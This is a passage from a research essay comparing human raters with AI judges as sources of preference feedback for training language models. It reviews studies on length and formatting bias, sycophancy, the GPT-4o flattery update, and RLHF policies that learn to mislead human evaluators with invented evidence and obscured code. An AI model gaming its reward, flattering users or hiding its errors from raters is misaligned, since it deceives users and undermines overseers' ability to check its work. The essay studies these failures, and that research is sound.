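|---|---|---|
| Longer | +41 | +48 |
| In the favoured position | +3 | +38 |
| Easier to read | +11 | −4 |
| More positive in tone | +8 | 0 |
| More formal | −15 | −4 |
| More repetitive | −5 | +9 |

Human raters and these judges differ most in position bias, but a policy can't learn to exploit that bias when the order of the responses is random. The difference in readability could matter more for training, because a policy controls how it writes. Human votes should push it towards plainer text, and these judges' verdicts towards denser text.

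The judges reacted almost twice as strongly as people to the same difference in length, with fitted coefficients of 252 for judges and 131 for people. The two figures for length look similar because they also depend on how much the answers in each dataset varied in length, an influence that the coefficients remove.

However, the people and the judges saw different answers to different questions. The ratings also adjust only for a model's overall quality, so a long answer could win because it was better than that model's other answers. The result for repetition is particularly doubtful, because when Hu and colleagues repeated answers three times in a row, GPT-4 preferred the ordinary versions.

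A comparison on the same answers should be fairer, and it gave the opposite result for length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, collected verdicts from six judges on answers that people had already rated. They assumed that

judge's score = β · human score + γ · features,

so a negative γ for length means that a judge values length less than people do. All six judges had a negative γ, between −0.39 and −0.83 on one benchmark and between −0.54 and −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, all six also favoured bold text more than people did. This fits Soumik's small check, in which two people chose markdown 57% of the time, less often than most of his judges.

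The result for length could be an artefact of the model, which assumes that a judge's score depends only on the human score and the measured features. If the score is also partly noise, and people tend to prefer long answers, then length will help to predict their votes even when the judge's score is known, and the judge will wrongly appear to undervalue length. The differences between judges fit this explanation. GPT-4.1, probably the most capable of the six, had the smallest gap on both benchmarks, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano had the largest. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates could be misleading if the model is wrong, and that the estimates describe associations rather than causes. It is therefore unclear whether people or judges have the stronger length bias.

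### Crowd workers and experts

Human raters also differ from one another. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions with deliberate flaws, then checked and edited the answers by hand. They collected verdicts on pairs of these answers from 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, and two judges, and turned them into chess-style ratings:

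| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The crowd workers, the experts and both judges all rated longer correct answers above shorter ones, which is reasonable if the extra words were informative. But the crowd workers also rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. The two judges rated long flawed answers above short correct ones only when the errors were minor, and the experts only when there was a single minor error. A policy trained on the crowd workers' verdicts could therefore gain more from long, false answers than one trained on either judge's.

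The experts saw only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain. The evidence on position bias is also unclear, because Wu and Aji describe the crowd workers as almost unbiased in one place and as clearly favouring the first answer in another.

Crowd workers and experts hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.51 between the two judges. It is therefore hard to say whether judges are biased "like people" without specifying whether "people" means crowd workers or experts.

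### Human preferences and longer answers

The best-documented effect of human feedback is that it makes answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. No live raters took part. The reward came from models that the researchers had trained on three collections of stored preferences:

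| Source of the preferences | Share of pairs in which the longer answer won | Average length before training, in tokens | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 55.7% | 100 | 230 |
| Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 | 257 |
| Automatically generated pairs | 63.1% | 59 | 94 |

The human comparisons favoured longer answers least, yet they led to the largest growth in length. The Stack Exchange answers had less room to grow, because many were already near the length limit. The reward models also exaggerated the preference for length in the data. Singhal and colleagues found that these models could learn little from most pairs and relied heavily on a few easy ones, in which the longer answer had usually won. With the reward model trained on human comparisons, only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

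To separate the effect of the preferences from that of PPO, the researchers also removed some of the Stack Exchange pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The policy's answers then shrank from 203 tokens to 148, so PPO alone had not caused the original growth. With the automatically generated pairs, balancing only reduced the growth, and answers still reached 82 tokens. The reward model trained on balanced human comparisons was right only 52.6% of the time, and the researchers report no policy trained with it. The clearest evidence that biased preferences lengthen answers therefore comes from Stack Exchange upvotes, which may reflect more than a careful comparison of two answers.

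### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to define than length, which is easy to count. It includes praising work because the user likes it and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers measure sycophancy without checking how people perceive the answers.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in existing human comparisons of answers. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about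 six percentage points.

They then optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, which had been trained partly on human preferences. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. For comparison, they used the same reward model with an added conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Choosing the best of several sampled answers with this version produced more truthful answers than choosing with the ordinary one. The ordinary reward model therefore favoured other qualities at the expense of some truthfulness, but its bias did not increase every kind of sycophancy.

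Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The habit of giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. That further training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the habit may appear before a model learns from any comparisons.

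The best-known case involved ratings from users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was flattering users and encouraging their doubts and anger. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the users' ratings, but it does show that a bias in one part of the reward can be harmless until developers change the balance between the parts.

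### Answers that convince people

A policy can also learn to make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, trained either on people's ratings of answers to such questions or on votes from Chatbot Arena. Too few human ratings were available for programming, so they imitated how people check code. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

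Live raters saw the answers only after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program:

| Source of the reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers to reading questions | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Votes on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
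| Two simple program tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy hardly changed under the flawed reward. Policies trained with actual correctness as the reward became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The trained reading policy invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, so the raters relied more on tests. In one example, its program passed all the tests the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and it was tidier and its errors were easier to find.

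These raters had played no part in the training, so the policies had learned to exploit weaknesses that the reward shared with people in general. Errors from self-play fooled outside judges in a similar way. Wen and colleagues also checked whether the raters had made less effort on the trained policy's programs, but the raters had spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds on average compared with 540. However, raters had only three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and with more time they might have been fooled less often.

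### The same pairs with human and AI labels

None of these experiments directly compares people with a judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did so by using the same pairs of answers twice, once with the original human labels and once with labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. They trained a separate reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a smaller PaLM 2 policy. People judged the results:

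| Measure | Before preference training | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of summaries, in characters | 132 | 161 | 164 |
| Summaries: win rate against the untrained policy | – | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the untrained policy | – | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

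The summaries grew 22% longer with human labels and 24% longer with AI labels, and length accounted for a similar share of the improvement in both cases. This is the most direct evidence that the two kinds of feedback cause similar drift.

The similarity is less surprising given how alike the labels were. On pairs where the human raters had been confident, the judge agreed with them 78% of the time, while people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in this kind of data. PaLM 2 L also had a position bias, but the researchers averaged its verdicts over both orders. They did not do a run with length-neutral labels, so the training algorithm could have caused some of the growth in output length in both policies. They also used another AI judge to help choose which version of each policy to keep, which may have made the two policies more alike.

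AI and human feedback didn't give the same results on every task. Policies trained with AI labels gave harmless answers more often than those trained with human labels, and adjusting for length widened the gap slightly. Lee and colleagues don't establish why the policies differed.

### What DPO learns from real annotators

The experiment most like the planted-bias tests of judges used 227 real annotators. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained policies by applying DPO directly to MultiPref, a public dataset that records which annotator made each choice. They used no reward model that could exaggerate a bias.

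The annotators favoured length and markdown about equally. When one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, it won about 73% of the time, and so did an answer with markdown against one without it. But training affected the two features very differently:

| Policy | Length before DPO, in tokens | Length after | Answers with markdown before DPO | Answers with markdown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
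| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 58% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 378 | 56% | 57% |

Both changes in markdown are within the margin of error. The size of a preference in the labels therefore poorly predicted the size of the drift, as it did in Singhal and colleagues' three datasets. One possible reason is that DPO is itself sensitive to differences in length.

The policies had nevertheless learned something about formatting. The amount by which DPO raises an answer's probability can serve as a score for that answer. On new pairs, these scores predicted the annotators' choices better when only one answer had markdown, by 6.6 percentage points for the small policy and 6.7 for the large one. A policy can apparently learn to favour a feature without using it much more often in its own answers, so researchers who only count features in generated text would miss this preference.

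To remove a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues changed the DPO formula to

−log σ( u + θ(δ⁺ − δ⁻) ),

where u is the expression inside σ in ordinary DPO, δ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the annotators' bias towards the feature, which the method estimates during training. If a long answer wins and θ already explains the win, the policy learns less from that pair. This correction removed 45% to 51% of the lengthening. The rest could come from the DPO algorithm, from bias that θ missed, or from longer answers being better.

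We can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right. If every answer with the feature were better by an amount c, and every annotator's bias towards the feature were smaller by c, the predicted votes would be the same. Researchers can therefore use the votes to show that one annotator favours long answers more than another does, but not how much of their shared preference is bias. They could separate quality from bias using matched answers, but they would have to collect new ratings for them.

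As a positive control, the researchers also planted a bias. They added a signature to the end of each answer and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured women's names over men's by about as much as the real annotators had favoured length and markdown. The small policy signed with a woman's name half the time before DPO and 96% of the time after it. The correction removed 89% to 91% of this shift. The experiment shows that DPO can absorb a shared bias almost completely, but not that it usually does, because a signature is easier for a policy to change than the length or layout of a whole answer.

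Estimating a separate bias for each simulated annotator produced nearly the same policy as estimating one for the whole group. Training doesn't show the policy which annotator cast each vote, so it can't reproduce one annotator's quirks, only what the group favours on average.

### Judges as stand-ins for people

This result supports using judges to study human feedback. If the policy responds only to the raters' shared bias, a large group of inconsistent people affects it in much the same way as a single rater with that average bias and some random noise. A judge is a convenient version of such a rater because its bias barely changes between measurements.

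People are harder to test in this way because they get tired, change their standards and remember earlier answers. Wen and colleagues showed each rater a question only once, because a person might judge it better the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human ratings may also contain no stable preference to measure. So if an AI judge has the same bias as people, it is a more practical way to study how that bias affects a policy.

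AI judges and human raters often have different biases. The estimated effect of readability has opposite signs in Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, and WildBench, which uses an AI judge. In Wu and Aji's test, the judges detected major factual errors that crowd workers missed. A policy trained with those judges would exploit different weaknesses. Even where both favour a feature, the judge's bias may be stronger, so an experiment with a judge is a better guide to the direction of the drift under human raters than to its size.

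People, unlike a fixed AI judge, can also learn during training. Someone who has read 50 padded answers may start to recognise padding and mark it down, while a judge with fixed parameters and a fixed prompt will keep rewarding it. The experiments described here didn't test this because none used live raters during training. Their policies learned from stored ratings, reward models or simple program tests, all of which stay the same while the policy changes. The similar results for human and AI feedback may therefore partly reflect the use of fixed feedback sources in both cases. Human raters who kept grading new answers might be harder to exploit, or they might be increasingly misled, as Wen and colleagues' raters were.

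Results from AI judges and people also may not be independent evidence. Developers usually train the models that serve as judges on human preferences, so a judge may favour long answers because people did. If policies trained on human and AI labels both write longer answers, the two results may have a single cause. Maia Polo and colleagues found that their six judges differed from people in similar ways, and suggest that similar training gave them common biases. The evaluation may also rely on AI judges. Singhal and colleagues measured their policies' win rates with AI annotators rather than people, and a policy rewarded only for length did about as well as one trained with a reward model. Longer answers may really have been better, or the annotators may have had the same length bias as the reward models.

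A judge that inherits people's biases is a better substitute for human raters but a worse independent check on results obtained from them. For example, judges and people both prefer longer answers. Experiments with a judge can show how this preference reaches the model being trained, but they can't confirm that people are wrong to have it.

A direct test would need people to rate new answers throughout training. Researchers could first measure how strongly a group of people favours padding on a set of matched answers, and choose a judge with about the same bias on that set. They would then train two copies of a policy, one on the people's ratings of its new answers and the other on the judge's, and repeat the matched test at intervals. If people learned to recognise padding, their bias should shrink and their policy's answers should stop getting longer, while the judge's policy continued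 to write longer ones. A third run, using a reward model trained on the people's first ratings, would show how much of the difference came from the raters' learning and how much from other differences between people and the judge.
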